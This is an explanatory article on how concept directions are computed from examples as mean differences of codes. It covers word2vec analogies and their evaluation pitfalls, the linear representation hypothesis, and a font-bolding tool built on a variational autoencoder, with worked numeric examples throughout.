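# Finding concept directions from examples and testing vector arithmetic in learned representations

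## How a set of examples becomes a direction

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that represents a human concept, such as smiling, bold type or truthfulness. Researchers find it by comparing the network's internal numbers on inputs that show the concept with those on inputs that lack it. They then use the vector to measure how much of the concept a new input has, or add it to the internal numbers while the network runs to change the output. The practice goes back to work on word vectors in 2013. It spread to image generators in 2015 and by 2023 had reached large language models, where it is called steering. The arithmetic takes a few lines, but whether the result means anything depends on how the network has arranged its numbers, and that varies a good deal between networks.

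### Codes, encoders and decoders

A network represents each input as a list of numbers, called that input's code. All the possible codes at one place in the network form a representation space, in which a code of 40 numbers is a point with 40 coordinates.

A useful picture to keep in mind is the variational autoencoder, a kind of network that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. It has two parts. An encoder turns an input into a code, and a decoder turns a code back into an output of the same kind as the input. The code is much shorter than the input, so the network cannot simply copy. Training adjusts both parts together until the rebuilt input comes close to the original, and a second term in the training objective keeps the codes near a bell-shaped cloud around the origin. (Strictly, the encoder gives each input a small cloud of possible codes. The centre of that cloud can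 serve as the code.)

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), an essay in the online journal Distill, describes such a network for typefaces. The network reduces a 64-by-64-pixel picture of one letter, which takes 4,096 numbers, to a code of 40 numbers. Changing the code and decoding it gives the letter in a different typeface.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which each layer of the model revises in turn. An activation is that vector at one layer. It serves as the code, and the later layers serve roughly as the decoder.

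### The mean difference

Suppose someone has collected inputs that show a concept and inputs that do not, and has encoded them all. The average of each group's codes is its centroid. The mean difference is the gap between the two centroids:

d = mean(codes with the concept) − mean(codes without it)

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, computed directions for face images this way. To edit an input with code z, one adds some amount a of the direction and decodes the result:

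z' = z + a·d

An edit thus requires choosing a starting point, a direction and a distance. *PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an interface for exploring image generators, lets the user control each of these separately. Setting a = 1 moves the code by the full gap between the groups, while a negative value of a removes the concept.

Codes of two numbers are enough to show the procedure.

| | With the concept | Without it | Difference |
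|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3,1) | (1,1) | (2,0) |
| Pair 2 | (5,2) | (2,3) | (3,−1) |
| Pair 3 | (4,3) | (0,2) | (4,1) |
| Average | (4,2) | (1,2) | (3,0) |

The centroids are (4,2) and (1,2), so d = (3,0). On average, the groups differ only in the first coordinate. For a new input with the code (1,4), adding d gives (4,4) and adding half of d gives (2.5,4). In a real system, the decoder would turn either result into an output.

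The same vector can also be used to score a code by taking the code's dot product with d, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products. The three examples with the concept score 9, 15 and 12, and the three without it score 3, 6 and 0. A cut-off at 7.5, the score of the point halfway between the centroids, classifies all six correctly. The new point scores 3 before the edit and 12 after it.

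The last column of the table shows the difference for each pair. These differences also average to (3,0), because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes this equivalence for the most common way of steering language models. Shuffling the partners doesn't change the result, as long as each example appears exactly once.

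Pairing therefore helps only through the choice of examples, since it doesn't change the calculation. When the two members of a pair share everything except the concept, subtracting one from the other cancels everything else. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), a tutorial, gives the simple example of subtracting the code of a person's neutral face from the code of the same person's smiling face. For language models, a pair is often one prompt with two endings. One of Braun's prompts offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and one copy ends with the impatient answer while the other ends with the patient one. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise computes differences within each question, which controls for the question's difficulty, topic and framing.

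*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) shows that a direction computed from labelled examples can also change an attribute that correlates with the label. White wanted to sharpen the blurry faces that variational autoencoders tend to produce, and computed a blur direction from human labels. Subtracting it sharpened the faces but also brightened them, apparently because the labellers were more likely to call dark pictures blurry. White then applied a blur filter to a large set of training images and subtracted the average code of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Each original differed from its copy only in blur, and the new direction sharpened faces without brightening them.

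Pairs also show how closely the differences between examples agree, which two centroids alone cannot show. In the table, all three differences point in roughly the same direction. Braun compared 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour, on the 2023 model Llama 2-7B-Chat, and found that steering was more reliable for sets whose differences agreed more closely.

### Four tests of a direction

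When someone reports that a concept direction "works", the claim may be any of these:

- *Reading*: the score tells inputs with the concept from inputs without it, including inputs that played no part in finding d.
- *Moving*: adding d changes the decoded output in the intended way.
- *Transfer*: the same d produces that change from other starting points, including ones unlike the original examples.
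- *Preservation*: everything else about the output stays as it was.

Reading is the easiest to check, since it requires no decoding. White tried the dot-product score on CelebA, a collection of some 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Averaged over the labels, its accuracy was 86% with a variational autoencoder and 84% with a generative adversarial network (an image generator trained to fool a second network that tries to spot fakes). The best purpose-built classifier in the comparison reached 87%. These averages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because some labels are lopsided. Few of the faces are bald, for instance, so a classifier that always answered "not bald" would also score well. On smiling, which about half the faces show, accuracy was 87% with the autoencoder and 68% with the adversarial network.

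A direction can pass the reading test and still fail at preservation. In the toy example, let the second coordinate stand for brightness, and suppose the three examples without the concept had all been darker by 2, at (1,−1), (2,1) and (0,0). Their centroid is then (1,0), and d becomes (3,2). This direction still separates the two groups, with scores of 11, 19 and 18 for the examples with the concept and 1, 8 and 0 for those without it. But the edit takes (1,4) to (4,6), which also makes the output brighter when only the concept was supposed to change. This is usually called entanglement, meaning that moving along one concept's direction also changes another concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same risk in language models, where a direction found from a finite set of examples can pick up anything else that varies with the concept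 in that set.

Moving a code along d also needs separate evidence. A higher score after the edit is not evidence, because adding a·d raises the score by a times d·d (9a in the original example) whatever the rest of the network does with the new code.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the codes of π0.5, a robot-control model. The probe, a linear function of the codes, estimated how much of a task remained. At the first layer of the model's language component, it accounted for 95% of the variation. The team then shifted the codes along the probe's direction, far enough to move its estimate ahead by a fifth of the task. The outputs of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions came no closer to those that belong to that later moment. The experiment was small, with five demonstrations and one injection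 layer, so it rules out only this particular intervention. The probe also captured less about the task than the 95% suggests. Its estimate hardly moved when the team changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, probably because it depended on the camera images alone.

A network can also use information that a probe reads only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the codes at the objects' positions could flip the network's answer, although a probe could read the count from those codes only weakly. At the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the codes at those positions, but swapping them had no effect.

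*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that a feature adds to a code from the vector that reads the feature back out. In a version of its example with simple numbers, "cat" adds (1,0) to a text's code for each unit of cat, and "happy" adds (1,1) for each unit of happiness. A text with c units of cat and h of happiness then has the code (c+h, h). The vector (1,−1) reads cat perfectly, since its dot product with that code is c + h − h = c. But adding (1,−1) to a code adds two units of cat and removes one unit of happiness, so the best vector for reading cat is a poor one for editing it. A mean difference estimates the adding vector, provided the two groups are equal in everything else, whereas a classifier is trained to find a reading vector.

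The direction d may not transfer to new starting points, because the same fixed vector is added to each one. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* points out that there is no prior reason to expect this to work. Li and colleagues treat vector arithmetic as a fast approximation that holds only locally, so a direction with a clear meaning around one point may lose it elsewhere.

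### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis would justify this approach. It holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in representation space, and the strength of the concept as the distance along that direction.

Researchers have used the phrase for several different claims. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: that simple probes can read concepts, that adding vectors can steer outputs, and that codes are sums of concept directions. Even in theory, the third can be true without the first. Garg and colleagues assume that codes are sums and ask how many numbers a code needs to hold m possible features, of which at most k are present at once. The requirement grows in proportion to k if any method of reading is allowed, but roughly with k squared if the features must be read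 by dot product.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain that much of the literature treats the hypothesis as a slogan. The strong version is that every feature a network uses is a linear direction. Known counterexamples contradict this, including the days of the week, which some language models represent on a circle. The weak version is that some features are linear directions, which is almost impossible to disprove because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the claim didn't cover. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify one model, one place in it, one concept and one dataset for each claim, and to state whether the model actually uses the concept or only makes it readable.

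Their demand for an exact concept matters because results can depend on how the concept is defined. The survey describes work on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that tried to distinguish white stones from black ones at each square reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like evidence against a linear representation. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% on the same network and board.

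A concept may also behave linearly without lying along a single line. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the important property is that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A concept with many variations could spread over a curved surface and still meet both conditions.

### The data manifold

Following even a good direction can lead to a code that doesn't correspond to any realistic input. Nearly all possible grids of 4,096 pixels look like static rather than a letter. Similarly, the codes of real inputs occupy only a thin, often curved region of representation space, which researchers call the data manifold. White notes that designers often give a representation space more dimensions than the data need, which leaves "dead zones" that training did not cover.

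In the toy example, the edited code (4,4) is close to (4,3), the code of a real input, so a decoder could plausibly decode it sensibly. Setting a = 5 gives (16,4) instead. The score rises to 48, but no example is nearby, and nothing in training determined what the decoder should produce there.

Moderate steps can also leave the manifold where it curves. If the codes of real inputs lie on a ring, the midpoint of a straight line between two of them falls inside the ring, where no real input has its code. The decoder still returns an output, which may be a sensible intermediate, a blur, or show ghosting, with two faint versions of the same thing. Braun suggests that in a language model, the later layers must then process activations unlike any that occurred in training, which can make the text incoherent, and that larger steps increase this risk.

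Nobody knows the shape of a large network's manifold, so White encoded many images that were not used in training and kept edits close to their codes.

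## Word vectors and the analogy of king, man and woman

Word vectors gave researchers their first widely known concept directions. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that uses a large body of text to compute one vector, often of a few hundred numbers, for each word in its vocabulary. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word, excluding those three, is "queen". The difference woman − man is used here as a concept direction for gender, a mean difference computed from a single pair.

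Word2vec stores a table with one row per word, and that row is the word's vector, or code. It has no encoder that takes in a whole sentence, so "bank" has the same code in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

### Learning a word from its neighbours

The version of word2vec in common use, skip-gram with negative sampling, keeps two vectors for each word: a word vector for when the word is at the centre, and a context vector for when it appears as somebody else's neighbour. Both start out random. Training then repeats three steps:

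1. Pick a word in the text and one of its neighbours, for example "king" and "crown".
2. Adjust the word vector of "king" and the context vector of "crown" so that their dot product rises.
3. Draw a few words at random and adjust the vectors so that the dot products of "king" with those words fall.

These steps don't involve analogies. Over billions of repetitions, the dot product becomes high for words that occur together more often than chance and low for words that occur together less often. Since training moves the vectors for both "king" and "queen" toward the one for "crown", the two end up with similar vectors.

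Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained their largest models on about six billion words of Google News. They counted words up to ten places away as neighbours, and sampled the nearer ones more often. (Their first version arranged the vocabulary in a tree instead of drawing random words. The theory below concerns the later version.)

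### The analogy test

To measure how well the arithmetic works, Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs for 14 relations, such as capital and country or adjective and superlative, and combined two pairs from the same relation to make each question. A list of 68 American cities and their states, for instance, produced about 2,500 questions. The full set, which later authors call the Google test set, has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar.

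In one question, the program must find the word that is to "small" as "biggest" is to "big". It computes biggest − big + small, then searches the vocabulary for the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Even a synonym of the expected word counts as wrong, and random guessing would almost never succeed in a vocabulary of a million words. The best model, with 1,000 numbers per word, scored 65.6%, and did about equally well on questions about meaning and questions about grammar. The best of the older, publicly available word vectors scored 24.6%.

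The method uses no decoder and instead searches for the word whose vector is nearest to the sum. The sum almost never coincides with the vector of an actual word, and the search returns the nearest word however far away it is. Even a poor sum therefore returns a real word, whereas an image decoder might turn an equally poor code into a visibly smeared image. Given the pair copper and Cu as an example, the method correctly returned Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but it returned "plutonium" for uranium.

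### Barring the input words

Mikolov and colleagues mention in parentheses that they exclude the question's own words from the search. For king − man + woman, the search cannot return "king", "man" or "woman". Most of the correct answers depend on this exclusion.

In the sum king + (woman − man), "king" is the start word and man–woman is the example pair. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the rule against answering with one of the three input words and tested vectors trained on Wikipedia and other web text. The nearest word to the sum was the start word in 93% of cases and the second word of the example pair in another 5%, so at most 2% of the answers could have been right.

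Suppose the step from "man" to "woman" is as long as the step from "king" to "queen". Adding the first step to "king" lands nearer to "queen" than to "king" only if it covers more than half the distance along the line between the two words. The angle between the two steps must therefore be less than 60 degrees, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. At 75 degrees, the step covers only about a quarter of the distance, and the nearest word is still "king". If "king" is excluded, the answer is "queen" as long as no other word is closer, so the test can give the correct answer even when the two steps are far from parallel.

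The results of Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, are consistent with this account. They used vectors from GloVe, a method related to word2vec, and a harder collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. Overall accuracy was 26.1% when the question's own words were barred as answers and 6.0% when they were allowed. For inflections, such as "student" and "students", allowing them lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 10.5%. Even then, the right inflection was among the three nearest words 72.2% of the time. The sum usually stayed close to the start word, and the right answer ranked just behind it.

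Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the comparison on the Google test set with the published Google News vectors. Accuracy fell from 74% to 21% when input words were allowed as answers. The 21% is still much higher than Linzen's result, so the size of the effect depends on the vectors. Their main concern was famous examples of gender bias. For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the standard program returns "homemaker". It could not return "computer programmer" because that was an input word, but it did so once Nissim and colleagues allowed it. Likewise, the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to" changed from "gynecologist" to "doctor". They object to the test because it excludes the unbiased answer in advance, but they do not deny that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods detect.

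### How much comes from the offset

Linzen also tested how well a program could do without the offset, while still barring it from returning the input words. His simplest baseline ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of the start word. It was right 70% of the time on plurals, because the closest word to a singular noun tends to be its plural, as with "banana" and "bananas". Subtracting the plural offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time. A high score on plurals is therefore weak evidence for a plural direction.

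Over all relations, however, the offset did contribute. The full method scored 60%, against about 24% for the nearest neighbour and about 31% for a baseline that adds the two vectors but skips the subtraction. The margin depended on how the vectors were trained. When Linzen used only context words at most two words away, the full method's score fell to 53%, but the nearest-neighbour baseline fell further, to about 11%. These vectors had the lowest analogy score of the three sets he compared but gave the best evidence for consistent offsets.

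Reversing the questions gives another check. If an offset leads from city to state, its negative should lead back equally well. But on reversal, accuracy fell from 69% to 17% for American cities and from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals. An obvious reason for the drop on cities is that many cities share a state, but this doesn't apply to the capitals. Linzen found that the changes across relations followed those of the nearest-neighbour baseline fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.72, so the test partly measures how crowded the neighbourhood of the start word is.

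Rogers and colleagues found a similar dependence on distance. The method was right 1.3% of the time when the start word and the right answer had a cosine similarity below 0.1, and 85.5% of the time when their similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9.

### Averaging over many pairs

A single example pair carries a lot besides the intended relation. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" with ten different example pairs. Apply–reapply worked, but tell–retell led to "betrothed", arrange–rearrange to "marrying" and appear–reappear to "marries". The start word and the target were the same every time, so the differences came from the example pairs.

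Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, replaced the single pair by the average offset over many. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, held out two of a relation's 50 pairs at a time, averaged the offsets of the other 48, and added the result to the held-out start words. This is the mean difference applied to words. (Mikolov and colleagues had already noted in 2013 that averaging ten pairs raised their best models' accuracy by about ten percentage points.)

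Drozd and colleagues compared this with a third method that uses no offset. It trains a classifier to recognise words of the target type, for example capitals, and looks for a word that the classifier accepts and that is also similar to the start word. With word2vec's skip-gram vectors, the average accuracies were:

| Type of relation | Example | One pair | Average offset | Classifier and similarity |
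|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | strong, stronger | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Encyclopedic | Athens, Greece | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Derivation | bake, baker | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Lexical | sofa, couch | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

Averaging added eight or nine points for inflections and encyclopedic relations, where the pairs evidently share something that averaging brings out. It did almost nothing for lexical relations. Adding more examples also has limited value. In a separate trial on Russian noun cases with up to a thousand pairs, accuracy levelled off at about 50.

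Inflections are the best candidates for a shared offset. The evidence is firmer for superlatives, where Linzen's baselines did poorly, than for plurals. Among encyclopedic relations, countries and capitals match one to one and score well, but in others, such as objects and their colours, many start words share the same answer.

That last property rules out an exact shared offset. If the same vector led from both "turtle" and "snake" to "reptile", then "turtle" and "snake" would be the same point. Synonyms and opposites have a different problem, because the relation holds in both directions. A vector that leads from "sofa" to "couch" and also from "couch" to "sofa" must equal its own negative, so it must be zero. The lexical group consists of synonyms, opposites, parts and wholes, and categories and their members, so its low scores are unsurprising.

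For derivation, the average offset reached only 15.2%, but the classifier method reached 45.6% on the same vectors. A linear classifier could read from the vectors which words are, for example, nouns ending in "-er", but adding one fixed vector to the verb did not lead to the right noun. Drozd and colleagues conclude that a low analogy score cannot show that a set of vectors lacks a relation. In the previous section's terms, the relation could pass a test of reading and still fail a test of transfer.

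### Why shared ratios become shared differences

Why should any relation have a shared offset, when training never asks for one? The answer begins with the values that the dot products settle on. As Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, recount, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec's training objective is at its optimum when

w · c = log( p(w,c) / (p(w) p(c)) ) − log k

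Here w is the vector of a word and c is the context vector of a neighbour. p(w,c) is the probability of finding the two together, p(w) and p(c) are their separate probabilities, and k is the number of random words drawn for each real neighbour. The fraction is a co-occurrence ratio, which equals 1 if the words occur together as often as chance would predict and 4 if they do so four times as often. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information.

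Now subtract the equation for "king" from the one for "queen". The terms for k and p(c) cancel, which leaves

(queen − king) · c = log( p(c | queen) / p(c | king) )

where p(c | queen) is the probability of meeting c near "queen". Suppose that for every context word this ratio is the same as the ratio between "woman" and "man". Then queen − king and woman − man have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors point in enough different directions to span the space, the two differences must be the same vector.

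Invented ratios for three context words make this concrete:

| Word | Near "crown" | Near "beard" | Near "her" | Base-2 logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | (0, 1, −1) |
| woman | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | (0, −1, 1) |
| king | 16 | 1 | 1/2 | (4, 0, −1) |
| queen | 16 | 1/4 | 2 | (4, −2, 1) |

Going from the male word to the female one leaves "crown" alone, divides "beard" by four and multiplies "her" by four, for commoners and royals alike. Using the logarithms as word vectors,

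king − man + woman = (4, 0, −1) − (0, 1, −1) + (0, −1, 1) = (4, −2, 1)

which is exactly "queen". The logarithm is essential, because it turns multiplying by a shared factor into adding a shared number. The same sum on the raw ratios gives (16, −1/2, 2), and no pair of words can occur together a negative number of times. A search among the four words would return "queen" even so, and nobody would notice the flaw.

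Real words are less tidy than this example, and Drozd and colleagues point out that Queen is also a band. We can represent this with a fourth context word, "guitar", which occurs near "queen" 16 times as often as chance and near the other three words exactly as often as chance. The vector for "queen" becomes (4, −2, 1, 4), while the sum becomes (4, −2, 1, 0). The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with "queen" and 0.79 with "king", so the answer is "king" unless the input words are barred, in which case it is still "queen".

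### When the ratios only roughly agree

Real ratios never match for every context word, so a theory also has to account for the errors. Allen and Hospedales do this by defining a paraphrase. "King" paraphrases "man" and "royal" together if the words found near "king" are distributed like the words found where "man" and "royal" both occur. They prove that the vector for "king" then equals the sum of the vectors for "man" and "royal" plus explicit error terms. One term measures how imperfect the paraphrase is. The others measure how far "man" and "royal" depend on each other statistically, both overall and near each context word. An analogy holds when the same added words turn "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen", with small errors in both cases.

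The proof applies to the full table of logarithms, which has one column for every word in the vocabulary. Compressing that table to a few hundred numbers per word could break the additive relationships, but Allen and Hospedales assume word2vec's compression roughly preserves them. They also warn that the compression can hide large errors, so a vector sum that lands near a word does not prove that the word paraphrases the words in the sum.

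*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives exact conditions instead. These use a score for each pair of words, equal to their pointwise mutual information plus the logarithm of how often they occur together. For an offset to hold exactly over a set of pairs, man–woman must have the same score as king–queen, man–king must have the same score as woman–queen, and the four words must satisfy a condition that places them in one plane. That last condition is strict in a space of several hundred dimensions. Allen and Hospedales object that the score lacks a clear motivation and that several of the underlying assumptions fail in practice. Their own account seems more useful for real vectors, where the question is how large the errors are.

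Neither account settles which compressed version of the table word2vec learns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, note that the best fit by ordinary least squares is the wrong answer. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never meet, so such a fit spends most of its effort on rare pairs. They replaced word2vec's training objective with a close approximation that they could solve exactly. With the simplest weighting of word pairs, its target for a co-occurrence ratio r is

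2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

For r = 2 this gives 0.67, close to the natural logarithm, 0.69. For r = 16 it gives 1.76, while the logarithm is 2.77, and for words that never occur together it reaches its minimum of −2. The same ratio therefore produces only roughly the same difference, and the agreement is best for moderate ratios.

The solution also describes how the model, starting from very small vectors, learns one direction at a time, beginning with those that account for most of the structure in the text. When trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the approximate models closely matched word2vec, and each of the strongest directions corresponded to a recognisable topic. The more abstract directions used to complete analogies also form during this process.

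### Words as lists of attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose a model of where the shared ratios come from. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine and royal, and each attribute multiplies the word's co-occurrence ratios by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. In the invented table above, for example, being royal multiplies the ratio for "crown" by 16 and halves the ratio for "beard" for both sexes.

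Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum with one term per attribute. With d attributes, the table of logarithms has at most d + 1 independent directions, however many words there are, and every analogy of this kind holds exactly. The raw ratios also contain directions for combinations of attributes, which disturb the analogies as the vectors get longer. On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, vectors built from logarithms beat vectors built from raw ratios.

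The model also accounts for an earlier finding that analogies still work after researchers remove every passage in which the two words of a pair occur together. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the table. Deleting the entries that link each word to its opposite on one attribute removes only 256 of them, or one in 256. The rest of the table still determines the direction, just as "crown", "beard" and "her" did in the example, which didn't use the number of times "king" occurs near "queen". Korchinski and colleagues deleted such entries from the Wikipedia table for one relation after another, and accuracy barely fell.

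The assumption that attributes are independent is strong, and it suits some relations better than others. "Strong" and "stronger" plausibly differ in one attribute that affects many adjectives in the same way. It is much harder to name an attribute that separates both "sofa" from "couch" and "car" from "automobile". Korchinski and colleagues list two further limits. Some attributes form hierarchies, which a flat list leaves out, and a word with several meanings, such as "bank", has one vector that mixes the co-occurrences of all its meanings.

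## A direction that makes typefaces bolder

An image decoder shows errors that a nearest-word search hides. Readers can see this in Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, which includes a working tool that makes letters bolder, more slanted or narrower by adding a concept direction.

### From a few fonts to a bolding vector

James Wexler trained the tool's variational autoencoder, whose codes have 40 numbers, on fonts from an existing collection. *Analyzing 50k fonts using deep neural networks* (Bernhardsson, 2016) describes the collection, which holds 56,443 fonts from the web, each with 62 characters (capitals, lower-case letters and digits). The collection is messy. Most fonts have no lower-case letters of their own, some show a rectangle where a character is missing, and one has a Power Ranger in place of the "c".

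Suppose a user wants a control for serifs, the small strokes that finish the main lines of a letter in typefaces such as Times New Roman. The user drags five to ten fonts without serifs into one box and five to ten fonts with serifs into another, and the tool computes the mean difference between the two groups' codes. Carter and Nielsen made the bold, italic and condensed controls the same way, from examples they had picked. Adding more of the bolding vector to a font's code makes the letter bolder, without anyone having to define boldness or write a program for it.

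All of this model's codes have the same length, or distance from the origin, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. Adding a vector to a code usually moves it off that surface. Carter and Nielsen mention in a footnote that a "more sophisticated" kind of addition keeps the length constant, but they don't explain it. The simplest candidate is to add as usual and then rescale the result to the original length.

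Adding the direction (2,0) to the code (3,4), which has length 5, gives (5,4), which has length of about 6.4. Rescaling the sum to length 5 gives roughly (3.9,3.1). The second coordinate has fallen from 4 to 3.1, even though the direction is zero in that coordinate. The result is close to plain addition for small steps but not for large ones. Adding ten times the direction gives (23,4), which rescales to about (4.9,0.9). As the steps grow, every starting font approaches (5,0) and loses what made it distinctive.

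### Bolding compared with thickening

In the bold version of Georgia, a serif typeface, the left stroke of the sample letter hardly changes, while the right stroke becomes much thicker, but only on one side. The bold versions of both Georgia and Helvetica keep the letter's original height. These designs differ from the obvious way to embolden a letter, adding pixels all around its edges, which also makes it taller.

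The tool's results resemble the designers' work in some of these ways. The letters stay roughly the same height. In a capital "A", simple thickening soon fills the enclosed space at the top. The tool keeps that space open by moving the bar down and thickening the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, which makes the letter easier to read.

Most of this skill must lie in the decoder, because the bolding vector is only 40 numbers and is the same for every starting font. Adding the vector moves a font's code toward the codes of bold fonts. The decoder has learned from thousands of fonts what letters in that region look like, including where the bar of the "A" goes. The same subtraction on raw pixels would produce one fixed grey picture, and adding it would darken the same pixels in every "A", whatever its shape. Bernhardsson averaged the pixels of all the fonts and got a legible but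 blurry alphabet. However, the evidence for the tool's skill is a handful of pictures, and Carter and Nielsen did not measure how often it preserves the space in the "A".

Lopes, Ha and colleagues (2019) trained a second font model, described in *A Learned Representation for Scalable Vector Graphics*, on 14 million characters. The network represents a font's style by 32 numbers, receives the identity of the character separately, and outputs commands for drawing lines and curves. They computed mean differences for bold, italic and condensed, and adding each one in varying amounts changed the characters smoothly. However, one wrong stroke early in a "3" can lead to further errors, and the outline of a "6" may fail to close. The directions were computed in the same way as in the font tool, so these faults come from the way the network draws rather than from the directions.

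The interface designer Bret Victor objected to a draft of the essay in a November 2017 email. Victor asked whether the tool gives users the bold font or the principle behind it, and argued that a tool for augmenting intelligence must leave people with a better understanding of their subject. In Victor's view, the results were "ugly fonts for ordinary people who don't know any better." The published essay concedes part of this by describing the principle about enclosed space as merely implicit in the model, so a user can apply the bolding vector without learning why the bar of the "A" moves.

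### Rough edges, fading serifs and a missing tail

At large steps toward bold, the edges of the letter become rough and its serifs begin to disappear. Carter and Nielsen expect a better generative model to reduce both problems. This is plausible for the rough edges, because a long step can take the code off the data manifold.

The direction itself could also be making the serifs fade. If the bold examples included a larger share of sans-serif fonts than the non-bold ones, the subtraction would capture some "sans-serif" along with "bold". Similarly, a smile vector can make faces more feminine if more women than men smile in the photographs. Filling the two boxes with the regular and bold versions of the same typefaces would rule this out.

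The capital "Q" has a different problem. Many of the fonts that the model generates lack its tail, and a better bolding vector would not fix this because the fault is in the model. Bernhardsson's experience with a separate network, trained on the same collection, suggests a possible cause. That network had trouble with thin lines because its training penalised a misplaced line twice as much as a missing one. Drawing a ten-pixel tail slightly too far to one side makes twenty pixels wrong, ten where the tail should be and ten where it shouldn't, whereas leaving it out makes only ten wrong. When the position is uncertain, leaving the tail out is therefore safer. Wexler's model may have lost the tail for another reason, but any objective that scores pixel by pixel creates a similar incentive.

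### One displacement for every font

Carter and Nielsen doubt that one fixed vector can suit every font, because designers embolden serif and sans-serif fonts in quite different ways. The two kinds probably need different vectors.

Suppose, for example, that each font's code has two numbers, and that sans-serif fonts become bold when their codes move 4 units along the first coordinate, and serif fonts when theirs move 4 units along the second.

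| | Plain code | Bold code | Step needed | Plain code + (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sans-serif | (1,4) | (5,4) | (4,0) | (3,6) |
| Serif | (4,1) | (4,5) | (0,4) | (6,3) |

The average plain code is (2.5,2.5) and the average bold code is (4.5,4.5), so the mean difference is (2,2). Adding this vector to a plain font's code leaves it about 2.8 units from the font's proper bold version, though it started only 4 units away. Scaling the vector up or down makes the error larger. Each shifted code is also closer to the other kind's bold version than to its own, so a serif font might well lose its serifs.

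The dot-product score does not reveal this. Both plain fonts score 10 and both bold fonts score 18, so the direction separates bold from plain perfectly. After the edit, the two plain fonts also score 18, the same as the true bold fonts.

*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves that no single displacement gives a smaller total squared error than the mean difference. Here the squared errors for the two fonts add up to 16. Using the sans-serif step (4,0) for both would fit the sans-serif font exactly but miss the other by a squared distance of 32.

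The vector also depends on the mix of examples. Makarov (2026) proves in *One Vector or Many?* that if each group has its own displacement, the overall mean difference is the average of those displacements, weighted by group size. If a user drags in eight sans-serif fonts for every two serif ones, in both boxes, the vector becomes 0.8 × (4,0) + 0.2 × (0,4) = (3.2,0.8). Sans-serif fonts now miss their target by only 1.1 units, but serif fonts miss by 4.5, which leaves them farther from their target than they started.

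The size of this problem in real fonts depends on how similar the displacements are. If the two steps had been (4,1) and (4,−1), their average, (4,0), would have worked well for both groups. Carter and Nielsen give a reason to expect the problem, but they did not measure the displacements in their model, so they don't show how large it is.

### Learning a map from plain to bold

Their alternative is to collect pairs of fonts, one plain and one bold, and train a second network to map the plain font's code to the bold one's. With data on intermediate weights, it could learn to produce any degree of boldness. In the example above, adding 4 to the smaller coordinate is enough. This takes (1,4) to (5,4) and (4,1) to (4,5), which are both exactly right.

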